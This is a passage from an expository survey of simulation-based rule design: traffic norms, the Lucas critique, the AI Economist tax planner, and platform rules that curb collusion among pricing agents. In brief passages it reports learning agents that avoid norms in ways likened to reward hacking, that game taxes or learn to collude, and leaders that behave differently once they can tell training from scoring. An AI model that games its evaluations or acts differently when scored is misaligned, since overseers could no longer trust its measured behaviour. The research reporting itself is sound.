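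All 100 runs ended with a set of norms that prevented collisions as long as cars obeyed. Morales and colleagues also compared the four norms with traffic lights. Cars needed 19 ticks on average to cross an empty junction, 27 under the norms and 46 with the lights. The lights let only one lane through at a time, so better-timed lights might have narrowed the gap.

IRON succeeded in every run even when cars broke the norms half the time, but it never settled on a set of norms when the violation rate was above 80 per cent. At the lower violation rates, 100 runs produced about 20 different sets. IRON stops at the first set that works well enough, without comparing it to others on delay or any other measure of welfare. A designer could therefore run IRON many times and use a welfare function to choose among the results.

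### Norms that agents would choose to keep

The cars in this experiment break every norm with the same fixed probability, whether obeying it means a long wait or no inconvenience. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey, though they asked what would happen if some did not. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different people design the agents, following some laws may be irrational.

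Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, dealt with this by letting norms compete. Cars start with different norms for the same situation, and a norm spreads when the cars using it do better than average:

new share = old share + old share × (norm's payoff − average payoff)

A car scores 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. In the paper's example, half the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. The first norm scores 0.25 and the second 0.6, for an average of 0.425. Because the second norm scores above average, the share of cars that give way rises from 50 to about 59 per cent in one round. Giving way to the left works as well as giving way to the right, as long as every car follows the same norm. Over 1,000 full simulations, cars learned to give way to the right in 49 per cent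 of the situations where one car had to stop, and to the left in the other 51 per cent.

The result depended on how much stopping counted against a car. If it counted as much as crashing, the population settled on never giving way, and the norms prevented no collisions. If it didn't count at all, every car gave way to every other car and none moved. A simulator that assumed obedience would have recommended the same give-way norm in all three cases. The competition can be used to predict which norms a population will adopt, but it can't make agents keep a norm that goes against their interests. Morales and colleagues left penalties for later work.

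Agents that learn can also get around a norm without openly breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program collects its reward without doing what its designer wanted.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had met the general form of this problem decades earlier. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, his 1976 critique of the large forecasting models of the time, wrote such a model as

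next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers fitted to past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist simulated the model under it and compared the outcomes, much as in the five-step procedure. Lucas pointed out that this works only if F and θ stay the same whichever policy the government chooses. But they summarise people's decision rules, and people choose those rules partly according to what they expect policy to be. Behaviour fitted under an old policy may therefore not hold under a new one. He concluded that simulating rival policies with such models could give "no useful information" about what the policies would really do.

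Lucas's objection applies even to models that fit well, because a perfect description of behaviour under the old policy could still fail under the new one. More data from the old policy would therefore not help. Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts, and noted that forecasters kept them accurate by constantly adjusting them to recent errors.

Household spending, the first case Lucas discusses, shows how a simulation can then lead a designer to choose the wrong rule. Suppose households spend 90 per cent of their *permanent income*, the constant yearly income that would be worth as much in total as the income they expect. Suppose also that, in the past, half the variation in income was permanent and half was temporary. A designer who fits this year's spending to this year's income will find that households spend 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 of each extra coin.

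The designer now wants to raise spending this year, with either a single grant of 20 coins or 10 coins every year from now on. The fitted rule treats all extra income alike, but real households know which policy is in force. If they value each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, a single grant of 20 raises their permanent income by only 0.05 × 20 = 1.

| Policy | Extra spending this year, fitted rule | Extra spending this year, real households |
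| --- | --- | --- |
| Single grant of 20 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 every year | 4.5 | 9 |

The single grant looks best in the simulation but actually does far worse. The fitted rule was correct on average for the mix of permanent and temporary changes in the old data, but each new policy brings only one kind of change.

### Learned behaviour, and what written rules still do well

One way to answer Lucas is to let the simulated agents learn. Tilbury recounts that Holland and Miller proposed such agents for economic models in the early 1990s. In 2020 Osoba and colleagues replaced some of the scripted agents in two policy models with reinforcement learners. The scripted agents already adjusted to experience, but only by formulas that the modellers had written. In the first model, 301 players repeatedly choose whether to go to a bar, and whoever is in the smaller group wins. A single learner that could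 see the last three results learned to win every round against the 300 scripted players it had trained with, but it did not always win against new groups of scripted players. Once a learner stops learning, it follows a fixed rule, so a designer would have to retrain it under every candidate policy.

In the flu model, the share of seasons without infection was a couple of percentage points higher for a learner than for a scripted agent. This doesn't necessarily make the learner more like a person. Its reward counted only infections, and vaccination carried no penalty, so the best strategy was presumably to get vaccinated every year. Neither experiment compared policies. Learning agents can address the Lucas critique only to the extent that their goals and way of learning match those of the agents they represent.

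Written rules also take little computation to run, which makes it practical to simulate large populations. Tilbury lists four weaknesses of agent-based models (the computation they need, the choice of behavioural rules, results that are hard to interpret, and randomness) and concludes that learning might help with only the choice of rules. Learning would increase the computation needed. A health official can also read the vaccination formula and object to one of its weights, which is much harder with a neural network.

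Fixed behaviour can also be more realistic when the real agents don't optimise. A warehouse robot with a fixed program will keep following it under a new rule until someone updates it. People often change their behaviour slowly, and Lucas himself expected most adaptation to be slow. Agents based on survey answers would probably predict how many people will get vaccinated next winter better than agents that have learned never to skip a vaccine.

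## Training agents and planner together: the AI Economist

Training a fresh set of agents under each candidate rule is practical for three rules but would take far too long for 1.8 billion tax schedules. Zheng and colleagues therefore used two-level learning, which trains the agents and the planner at the same time. They named the system the AI Economist and published its final version in *Science Advances* in 2022.

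### A small economy with ten tax years

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents, or 40 by 40 for ten. Agents collect wood and stone and spend one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which stays the same throughout a run. Agents can also buy and sell wood and stone for up to 10 coins a unit. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour, but only building brings new coins into the economy.

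A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets the seven bracket rates at the start of each year. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents.

| | Each agent | The planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees | The 11 × 11 cells around it, its own skill, coins and goods, the market, the tax rates, last year's incomes without names | Everyone's coins and goods, the market, the tax rates, last year's incomes with names |
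| Doesn't see | Other agents' skills | Anyone's skill, or the map |
| Chooses | One of 50 actions at each step: 44 buying and selling orders, four moves, building, or doing nothing | Once a year, one of 21 rates for each bracket, or no change |
| Reward | The change in its own utility | The change in welfare |

Utility and the two versions of welfare follow the formulas given earlier. Each reward is the change in utility or welfare since the previous step, so without discounting the rewards would add up to the total change over the run. Training weights each step 0.2 per cent less than the one before, so a gain in the last step counts for about 14 per cent of the same gain at the start.

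The agents and the planner each use a neural network that turns what they observe into a probability for every available action. They train by *proximal policy optimisation*, a common reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely after it turns out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the probabilities. All the agents share one network, but they can still behave differently because its inputs include each agent's skill and surroundings.

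### Why joint learning is unstable

The planner and the agents are part of each other's environment. When the planner raises a tax rate, a way of working that was profitable may no longer be, and the agents have to learn another. The same tax schedule then produces a different welfare score, so what the planner learned from the old score may be wrong. Both sides also try random actions to learn, which makes each other's environment noisier.

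Training is hardest at the start, when agents act at random and most of their actions use labour without earning anything. Taxes can then take most of the little they earn. If the tax rate is 100 per cent and the revenue is split equally among four agents, an agent that earns 20 coins by building a house ends up with only 5 of them. Agents may learn to do nothing and stop exploring before they discover how to earn a living. There would then be almost no production whatever rates the planner chose, so it would learn nothing about taxing agents that work.

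Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties in stages, a technique known as *curriculum learning*. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the penalty for labour starts low and rises gradually. The second phase, which lasts a billion steps, or ten million tax years, introduces taxes under a ceiling that also rises gradually.

They also kept the planner random at first, by adding a bonus for *entropy* to its reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is:

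entropy = −(average of log π)

where π is the probability of the action chosen. A planner that picks evenly among 21 rates has an entropy of log 21, about 3.0, and one that always picks the same rate has an entropy of 0. While the bonus is large, the planner does best by setting taxes almost at random. As the bonus shrinks, it starts to favour the rates that raise welfare.

The random taxes prepare the agents for the planner's later choices. Agents see the current rates, so after experiencing a wide range of tax schedules they have learned how to work under each. When the planner tries a new schedule, they can adjust at once instead of retraining. In the 2021 version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues explain that the instability depends on how close the agents are to a best response while the planner is learning.

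The planner's score fell while the random taxes were phased in, and began to rise after about 30 million steps. When the entropy bonus shrank too quickly, the planner never improved. Even with the full curriculum, its score fluctuated for much of the early training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that such curricula are necessary in practice but have no theory behind them. A designer therefore has to tune how fast the labour costs, the tax ceiling and the randomness change, and a poor choice can make good rules look bad.

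### A check against a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tried the method where theory already supplies the best tax. In their one-step economy, 100 agents each choose once how many hours l to work. An agent with hourly wage ν earns νl, and the work costs it c·l^δ in utility, where c and δ are fixed numbers. At a marginal tax rate τ, another hour brings in (1 − τ)ν and costs cδ·l^(δ−1). The agent does best by working until the two are equal:

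l = [(1 − τ)ν / (cδ)]^(1/(δ−1))

(This ignores the hundredth of its own tax that each agent gets back.) Economists describe the response by an *elasticity*, the percentage by which income rises when the share the agent keeps, 1 − τ, rises by 1 per cent. Here each agent's choice is independent of the others', and the elasticity is 1/(δ − 1) for every agent, so with δ = 3 it would be 0.5.

For economies like this one, Saez derived the best marginal rate at each income:

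τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

Here e is the elasticity, G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than this income, and a measures how many people earn about this much relative to how many earn more. A higher rate at 100 coins takes money from everyone who earns more than 100, which is worth more to the planner when G is low. It also discourages people who earn about 100 from earning more, which does more harm when a and e are high.

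The AI Economist's tax rates and welfare closely matched those of the Saez formula. No tax and a simplified version of the 2018 US federal schedule both gave much lower welfare. So joint training can find the best rule when every agent acts once and alone. This comparison can't show that it also does so in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade for ten years and there is no formula to compare against.

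### Results with four and ten agents

In Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the same three alternatives, recalculating the Saez rates from the incomes that agents had recently reported. With four agents on an open map, the learned taxes beat the Saez rates by more than 8 per cent on weighted utilities and more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The learned taxes also came first on four other maps, where water divided the agents between a half with wood and stone and a half with only stone. On one of these maps, however, their lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity could have been due to chance.

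The comparison favored the Saez formula in one respect, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that made it perform best on each map. But the planner could choose all seven rates freely and change them every year in response to the state of the economy it observed, whereas the Saez rates had to follow a formula made for a different kind of economy. The best fixed set of seven rates would have been a stronger baseline, and would also have shown how much of the gain came from adjusting taxes from year to year. The smaller gains with ten agents are a reason for caution about larger populations, though two population sizes tested on different maps are not enough to establish a trend.

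With four agents, the planner set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the neighbouring ranges of 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. The most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the alternatives, and the least skilled earned 9 per cent more from trade.

The agents also divided up the work without being programmed to. Skilled agents bought materials and built houses, while less skilled agents gathered wood and stone to sell. Materials for one house are worth 10 coins to the least skilled builder and 30 to the most skilled, so both gain if they trade at 16. This division of labour suggests that the agents had learned to respond to incentives. It is weaker evidence that the economy is realistic. The resemblance between its incomes and those in the United States is no evidence of realism, because Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and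 labour costs to produce it.

### Moving income between years

High-income agents in Gather-Trade-Build found they could pay less tax by shifting work from one tax year to another. Zheng and colleagues call this *tax gaming*. Suppose the rate is zero on the first 39 coins of a year's income, 50 per cent from there to 160, and zero again above that. An agent that earns 160 coins every year pays 60.5 a year, or 121 over two years. If it earns 39 coins in one year and 281 in the next, its income is the same but it pays only 60.5 over the two years. Tax gaming differs from tax evasion, which is impossible in their economy because agents can't hide income.

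Bunching income into some years lowers an agent's tax only where a higher band of income has a lower rate than the band below it. Under a progressive schedule, a coin moved from a low-income year to a high-income one is taxed at the same rate or a higher one, so bunching never saves tax. Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the progressive US schedule.

A designer who calculated revenue from steady yearly incomes would expect twice what the agent in this example pays. The AI Economist avoided that mistake because its planner learned while the agents were already gaming the taxes. Its schedules lost more revenue to gaming when they raised more, yet still collected the most overall. But the agents could only use the forms of tax avoidance the program allowed. Real taxpayers can also hide income, move abroad or lobby for an exemption. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive",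 partly because the ranking of the taxes depends on leaving out such responses.

### An accurate estimate that leads to the wrong tax

A government that wants to use the Saez formula has to know the elasticity e, and would normally estimate it from data. Zheng and colleagues did the same inside the simulator. They trained agents under a range of flat taxes, recorded the total income Z under each, and fitted a line:

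log Z = e × log(1 − τ) + constant

The slope was about 0.87. They then tried many values of e in the formula, trained agents under each resulting schedule, and compared the welfare. Welfare was highest with e at about 3, under both welfare functions.

With G = 0.2 and a = 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 31 per cent when e is 0.87 and 12 per cent when e is 3.

The paper attributes this to trade. Only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the tax rate in that bracket rises, that agent buys less wood and stone, the price falls, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their own tax rates haven't changed. Saez's analysis misses this loss because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. A higher value of e compensates by lowering the tax.

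Trade may not be the whole explanation, because the regression used the total income of all the agents, so 0.87 already includes some of trade's effects. Tax gaming and the ten-year horizon also depart from Saez's assumptions, and either could have contributed. A designer could find the value 3 only by running the whole simulation under many tax schedules, which would leave little need for the formula.

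The formula produced the wrong schedule because it left out trade, and better data on total income could not have revealed that omission. The estimate used in the formula was a fair summary of how total income responds to flat taxes. The Lucas critique doesn't explain this failure, because these agents had adapted to every flat tax before anyone recorded their incomes.

### The best schedule belongs to its setting

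Zheng and colleagues trained the system five or ten times in each of 12 settings, which differed in their combination of map, number of agents and welfare function. They measured the distance between two learned schedules as the square root of the summed squared differences in their rates. The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. If the differences were spread evenly over seven brackets, they would be about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket, respectively. A pair of runs from different settings was further apart than a pair from the same setting about 98 per cent of the time.

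The schedules agree closely across runs within a setting, so they aren't just luck, but this doesn't prove that they are the best available. All the runs followed the same curriculum, starting from agents trained without taxes, and Rawat points out that nobody has tested whether other starting points lead to other outcomes. Agents first trained under high taxes might have led the planner to choose different schedules.

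A seemingly minor change in the setting could greatly change the planner's tax rates. On the divided maps, when the two most skilled agents started in the half with both materials, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those two agents started in the poorer half, it did the opposite. A designer who was wrong about which agents had access to wood would therefore have set the higher rates on the wrong incomes.

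That mistake might reduce welfare only slightly, because two very different schedules can score almost the same, for instance if they differ mainly in a bracket that few agents reach. To measure the loss, or regret, a designer would have to take the schedule learned on one map and run it on another.

### Limits and criticisms

Zheng and colleagues say that their taxes are not ready for real use. The simulated economy leaves out most of the choices that real people face and isn't based on real-world data. In the first version of the paper, from 2020, they also note that the planner needs to observe everything relevant to the best tax. Their planner sees exactly what every agent owns, which an online marketplace might know about its traders but a tax office usually doesn't know about taxpayers.

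The AI Economist team suggests that future work should make learned policies robust to gaps between simulation and reality. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, more bluntly blame the simulated world of wood and stone for the poor transfer of what planners learn there. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by David Parkes of the AI Economist team, cautions that results from any such simulation are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted to data.

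All the agents in the AI Economist share one network, even though the study is about how different people respond to taxes. Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, argue that sharing a network steadies training and still lets agents act differently, because each agent's traits are part of what it observes. The division between builders and gatherers supports the second claim. But when one agent discovers something, all of them learn it at once. Agents from several companies, trained on different data at different times, would presumably adapt less evenly.

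The assumption that agents are rational is easier to defend for taxes than for most rules, because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. Zheng and colleagues accept that it is less suitable elsewhere. They also claim that the AI Economist escapes the Lucas critique by design, since its agents adapt together with the policy. That is true of the simulated agents, but they had up to ten million tax years to adapt, which no human taxpayer has.

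It is also unclear how rational the agents had become. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, object that work of this kind rarely checks whether the agents have reached an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the agents haven't, the planner's score comes from a population that is only partly trained. Dwarakanath and colleagues tried an alternative, Policy Space Response Oracles, which trains one agent at a time against the current strategies of the others and adds each new strategy to a growing list. In their model, with households, firms, a central bank and a government, agents trained this way had less to gain by switching strategies than agents that had all learned at once. Rawat similarly objects that nobody has specified which equilibrium the AI Economist's joint training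 is supposed to reach, and that "convergence" just means that further training no longer changed anything.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the planner can learn properly. In their test game, two of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other three can leave through a door and collect 10 each. The planner can reward agents for pulling the lever. Its best strategy is to give two agents just over 1 each, which leaves a total of about 26 (30 collected at the door, minus 2 lost at the lever and 2 given by the planner). But the agents need many runs to learn that pulling the lever has become worthwhile, so in the run where the planner offers the reward, its total falls by the amount it gives and does not yet include any benefit. An ordinary reinforcement learning planner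 solved this game in only one of eight attempts, and that attempt reused the random seed from the tuning stage.

Their own planner looks one step ahead. It sets a payment, lets the agents update their behaviour once, and runs the game again with the updated agents. It then works out how the payment affected the update, and how the update affected welfare:

effect of payment on welfare = sum over agents of (effect of payment on the agent's update) × (effect of the update on welfare)

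This planner found the best payments. In a smaller version of Gather-Trade-Build, it also beat the US schedule and a re-implementation of the AI Economist without a curriculum. The re-implementation didn't beat the US schedule even with a curriculum.

Yang and colleagues' own explanation of this failure limits how far it counts against the original results. They point out that agents earn something at almost any tax rate, so a tax planner always gets some feedback, though with a slight delay. Their test was also much shorter, at 20 million steps (200,000 episodes of 100 steps), while the original planner only began to improve after about 30 million. Their method has a drawback too, because the planner must know how each agent's network updates or build an imitation of it. Still, the failure is consistent with their complaint that the curriculum is hard to tune.

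Looking only one update ahead can also be too short-sighted. In one run with a curriculum, Yang and colleagues' planner taxed the skilled agents so heavily that by episode 1,300 everyone's income was almost equal. Welfare was higher than at any of the later points the researchers examined, because the agents had not yet reacted to the tax. They then worked less, and production fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner changed its tax policy and production recovered, but anyone who had stopped the search at episode 1,300 would have chosen the wrong tax.

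Finally, the learned taxes are hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive account of why the rates rise and fall as they do. They take the differences in rates between maps as evidence that the method adapts, but those differences could just as well reflect quirks of the simulator, and nobody can tell which without an explanation. They also suggest that simpler taxes may reduce welfare. A designer could measure that loss by allowing the planner only rates that rise with income, which would also end tax gaming.

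### Larger economies and more than one planner

The AI Economist team applied the same approach to the Covid-19 pandemic in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021). They describe the work as a proof of concept and don't endorse using it to make policy. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the simulator combined models of how the disease spreads and how lockdowns cause unemployment, and the planner found a policy predicted to keep deaths low without too many job losses.

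TaxAI, from 2024, enlarged the tax problem to as many as 10,000 households, with settings taken from US data. Rawat describes a later system in the same environment where each household responds to the population's overall distribution instead of to every other household separately, so computation grows in proportion to the number of households rather than its square. Its taxes produced four times the output per person of the Saez rates and 19 times that of the US schedule. No real tax reform raises output by anything close to that, so we can probably learn more from these figures about how badly the simulated economy fares under the alternatives than about taxes.

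Mi and colleagues built EconGym in 2025 to cover more than taxes. It offers 11 types of participant, including pension authorities and commercial banks, which users can combine into more than 25 economic problems. In its harder problems, AI agents guided by classical economic methods did best. (*LLM Economist*, also from 2025, keeps the planner and the workers but uses language models for both.)

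All these systems have a planner with no rivals. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, let several governments compete for capital. Each period, a government loses capital in this proportion:

share of capital lost = φ × (its capital tax − the average capital tax)

A government with a below-average tax gains capital instead. The best tax in one economy now depends on what the planners in other economies are learning. Training still needs a curriculum, which raises φ gradually so that the governments learn to manage their own households before they have to compete. With two governments, this method produced 4.1 per cent more output than a standard one in which every participant learns independently, and inequality of income and wealth was about 5 per cent lower. The economy was the same in both cases, so these differences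 show how much a planner's results can depend on the training method.

Training also takes far less time now. Rawat estimates that the original Gather-Trade-Build experiments took several thousand hours of graphics-processor time. Montagnani and colleagues report that a faster version, EconoJax, trains 100 agents in fifteen minutes, while the original program took days. Their own simulator, JaxMARL-BC, handles 200,000 households but has no government to set taxes.

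They attribute macroeconomists' reluctance to use these methods partly to slow training and partly to the lack of any connection with models that economists already trust. They therefore checked that their households reproduce one such standard model when all of them are equally productive. They then trained the economy 110 times, varying how much households differ in the return they earn on capital, to see which version best matched real data. This took two hours, whereas it would previously have taken more than a month. At that speed, a designer who isn't sure which economy is right could train a planner in a hundred of them.

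## Scoring a rule only after agents have re-learned: platform rules for pricing agents

Yang and colleagues' tax planner scored well at episode 1,300 only because the agents had not yet reacted to its taxes. Rewarding a planner only after the agents have adapted prevents this mistake. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to an online marketplace whose sellers use pricing programs. As the leader in a Stackelberg game, the marketplace commits to a rule for which sellers to display. The sellers then learn to set prices under that rule, and the marketplace counts its reward only after they have learned.

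Brero and colleagues look for the rule that gives the highest welfare after the sellers' learning program has run, even if the sellers haven't reached a best response. They call this a *behavioural* Stackelberg problem.

### Two sellers who learn to keep prices high

In their market, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply, and buyers can also buy nothing. If a displayed seller charges p, its share of the buyers is

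D = exp((2 − p)/0.25) / [1 + sum over displayed sellers of exp((2 − their price)/0.25)]

A hidden seller sells nothing. The platform's welfare function is consumer surplus, which in this model is

W = 0.25 × log[1 + sum over displayed sellers of exp((2 − their price)/0.25)]

If each seller chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 from each. When both charge 1.93, either could cut its price to 1.60 and earn 0.41, but only until its rival responded. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors showed that simple learning programs can learn to keep prices high in such a market, although nobody tells them to and they can't communicate. Brero and colleagues also cite a study that found higher mark-ups where German petrol stations used pricing software.

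The simulated sellers use *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price it could charge, given last round's prices. After each round it updates the entry it used:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value available next round)

A seller usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Exploration becomes rarer over time.

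### Why early rewards mislead

Once the sellers have posted their prices, hiding one of them can only lower consumer surplus, because buyers lose an option. When both sellers are shown at a price of 1.24, consumer surplus W is 0.94, and when only one is shown it is 0.77. Hiding a seller is therefore worthwhile only if it leads sellers to charge less later. A planner rewarded in every round loses reward as soon as it imposes a strict rule, while the benefit comes much later.

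The formula for W shows how large the effect can be. In Brero and colleagues' simulation, sellers choose among five prices: 0.95, 1.24, 1.53, 1.81 and 2.10.

| Rule | W while both sellers price at random | W after they have learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display everyone | 0.79 | 0.41, if both settle at 1.81 |
| Display only sellers at 1.24 or below | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Brero and colleagues give the sellers 50,000 rounds to learn, and about 79 per cent of each seller's prices in those rounds are random. A planner that summed its rewards over all these rounds would mostly measure the first column and choose the wrong rule.

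*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; extended October 2026) isolates the problem in a smaller game. A leader and a follower each choose A or B. If both choose A, the leader gets 2 and the follower 0.001. If both choose B, the leader gets 1 and the follower 2. If they differ, the follower gets nothing. A leader that commits to A will eventually get 2, because the follower does slightly better by also choosing A, but the follower learns this slowly because it gains so little. The follower had ten practice games before the final one. All 25 trained leaders ended with a payoff of 2 when only the final game counted, but only five did when the practice games counted too.

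With a penalty of 5 to the leader for each mismatch, none did. Two mismatches are enough to explain this, because over eleven games A then earns the leader 9 × 2 − 2 × 5 = 8, while B earns 11 if the follower matches it from the start. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that counting the practice games is reasonable for a leader who cares about the transition, for instance because the followers are people. A government may reasonably reject a tax that will be best in ten years if the years until then would be bad.

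### A cap just above cost

Brero and colleagues search among *threshold rules*, under which the platform displays every seller whose price is at or below a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed number or can depend on the posted prices.

They prove that some threshold rule brings consumer surplus as close as one likes to its maximum. Suppose the threshold is c + η, where c is the sellers' cost and η is small. A seller that charges more than this is hidden and earns nothing, and one that charges c or less earns nothing or makes a loss. In between, a small price increase changes a seller's profit at the rate

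D × [1 − (p − c)(1 − D)/0.25]

When p is within 0.25 of cost, the bracket is positive whatever the rival charges, so both sellers raise their prices to the cap. This is the only equilibrium of a single round. If the sellers know which round is last, neither can credibly threaten to do anything else in that round, so neither gains from cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The sellers can't sustain high prices, and buyers can still choose between two products at almost the lowest possible price.

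The proof doesn't depend on Q-learning, but the platform has to know the sellers' cost, c. If the real cost is above the cap, no seller can sell without a loss, so the market closes.

### An episode with two phases

The method's name, *Stackelberg POMDP*, includes the abbreviation for "partially observable Markov decision process", a standard model of a decision-maker that sees only part of the situation. Here the platform sees the prices but not the sellers' tables or their costs. Each training episode tests one rule:

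1. In the equilibrium phase, the sellers start exploring afresh and learn for 50,000 rounds under the rule. The platform's reward is zero throughout.
2. In the reward phase, the sellers stop learning and exploring and play 30 more rounds. The platform earns the consumer surplus from each.
3. The platform updates the neural network that chooses its rule, and the next episode begins.

Training lasted 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes of about 50,000 rounds each, and took 18 hours on one processor core. The episode length was a compromise, since longer episodes would have left time for fewer updates. The sellers were still picking about 61 per cent of their prices at random when the first phase ended, so Brero and colleagues switched off this exploration for the second. Once settled, the sellers usually repeat one pair of prices or a cycle of two or three pairs, and 30 rounds are enough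 to cover either pattern.

The platform must also keep to one rule for the whole episode. Reinforcement learning normally varies the platform's actions at random, so the sellers would be trying to learn a rule that kept changing. Brero and colleagues therefore stored the platform's first decision for each pair of prices and reused it until the episode ended. Without this step, training barely improved the rules.

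A leader that can tell the learning phase from the scoring phase will cheat. Gerstgrasser and colleagues demonstrated this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the follower adapted to the leader's answers about how it would play. Leaders that knew the phase answered that they would cooperate and then defected, which earned them 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for leaders that didn't know it. The higher score doesn't help a rule-setter, because the followers had adapted to a rule that was never in force.

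Finally, the planner has to learn from its actions in the first phase even though they earn no reward. Suppose a leader plays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A follower watches one play and copies it. The leader then plays again and earns twice the follower's number, minus its own, so its expected payoff is 2p − p = p, and it should always play 1. But if it learns only from the final play, it treats the follower's number as fixed and learns that playing 1 lowers its payoff by 1. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained both versions for 1,000 updates. Leaders that learned from both plays had an average payoff of 0.989, compared with 0.011 for those that learned only from the final play.

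### The comparison with hand-made rules

The economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest had already designed two rules by hand, each of which displays only one seller. The first chooses the cheaper seller, and the second takes past prices into account. Brero and colleagues found that both raised consumer surplus compared with displaying everyone, and that the second did better. But displaying only one seller leaves consumers with less variety, and W can't exceed 0.77 unless that seller sells at a loss.

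The rules from the Stackelberg POMDP came close to the maximum of about 0.94 in all ten runs, whether the threshold was fixed or depended on prices. The platform displayed both sellers, and both charged 1.24, the lowest price above cost. Brero and colleagues also trained platforms that learned alongside the sellers and earned a reward in every round, a form of two-level learning without commitment. These platforms used the same kinds of threshold but did no better than the second hand-made rule, so the difference came from when the platform earned its reward and how it treated the sellers' response.

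The platform still learned good rules when it had no access to the sellers' tables during training, and when sellers restarted their exploration at random moments. It also did well with a cruder welfare function based only on the number of sellers displayed, which raised the score, and their prices, which lowered it. A real platform could calculate that score without knowing how much buyers value the products.

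### What happens when costs rise

All these rules came from a simulator in which the sellers' cost was 1. Brero and colleagues then tried them on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. The fixed threshold produced zero consumer surplus because it displayed only sellers that charged 1.24 or less, and at the new costs a seller charging that little would lose money on every sale.

The price-dependent threshold wasn't automatically safer. After ordinary training, the sellers always enter the reward phase charging 1.24, so the platform can hide all sellers at higher prices without reducing its reward. Brero and colleagues therefore made both sellers quote random prices in 40 per cent of the reward rounds, so that hiding an expensive seller could reduce the platform's reward. The price-dependent rule then became much more open, continued to serve buyers when costs were higher, and still reduced collusion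 substantially at a cost of 1.

Random prices did not fix the problem with the fixed threshold, because a strict cap still scores higher in training than a looser one and still closes the market when costs rise. With 40 per cent random prices, a cap of 1.24 has W = 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.81. A cap of 1.53 lets the sellers settle at 1.53 and has W = 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.69. A price-dependent threshold could, for example, display two expensive sellers but hide an expensive one whose rival is cheap, so that undercutting remains profitable.

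This result is encouraging for a simulator with the wrong cost, but it is limited because both sellers always had the same cost and the test covered only two new cost values. Random prices are also a rough substitute for uncertainty about costs, because sellers whose costs rise will raise their prices in response, not at random.

### Training on more than one cost

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' 2026 version, the sellers' cost is 1.0 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the platform can't see which. The sellers choose among 15 prices and learn until their preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The platform tests each rule at both costs and averages the two scores.

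The best fixed cap is now 1.55, the lowest available price above the higher cost. A cap of 1.08 would give buyers a surplus of about 1.10 at the low cost but nothing at the high one, for an average of 0.55. The cap of 1.55 scores 0.64 at both costs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a hand-made rule with two price bounds. Under this rule, the platform displays both sellers if both charge 1.31 or less, neither if both charge more than 1.55, and otherwise only the cheaper one (or both if they tie). The lower bound limits how far sellers push each other's prices down. *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (2025), a theoretical study of Amazon's "Buy Box", gives another reason for such a limit, which is that prices can fluctuate when a platform rewards low prices without restraint.

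| Rule | W at cost 1.0 | W at cost 1.5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Two-bound rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 training runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

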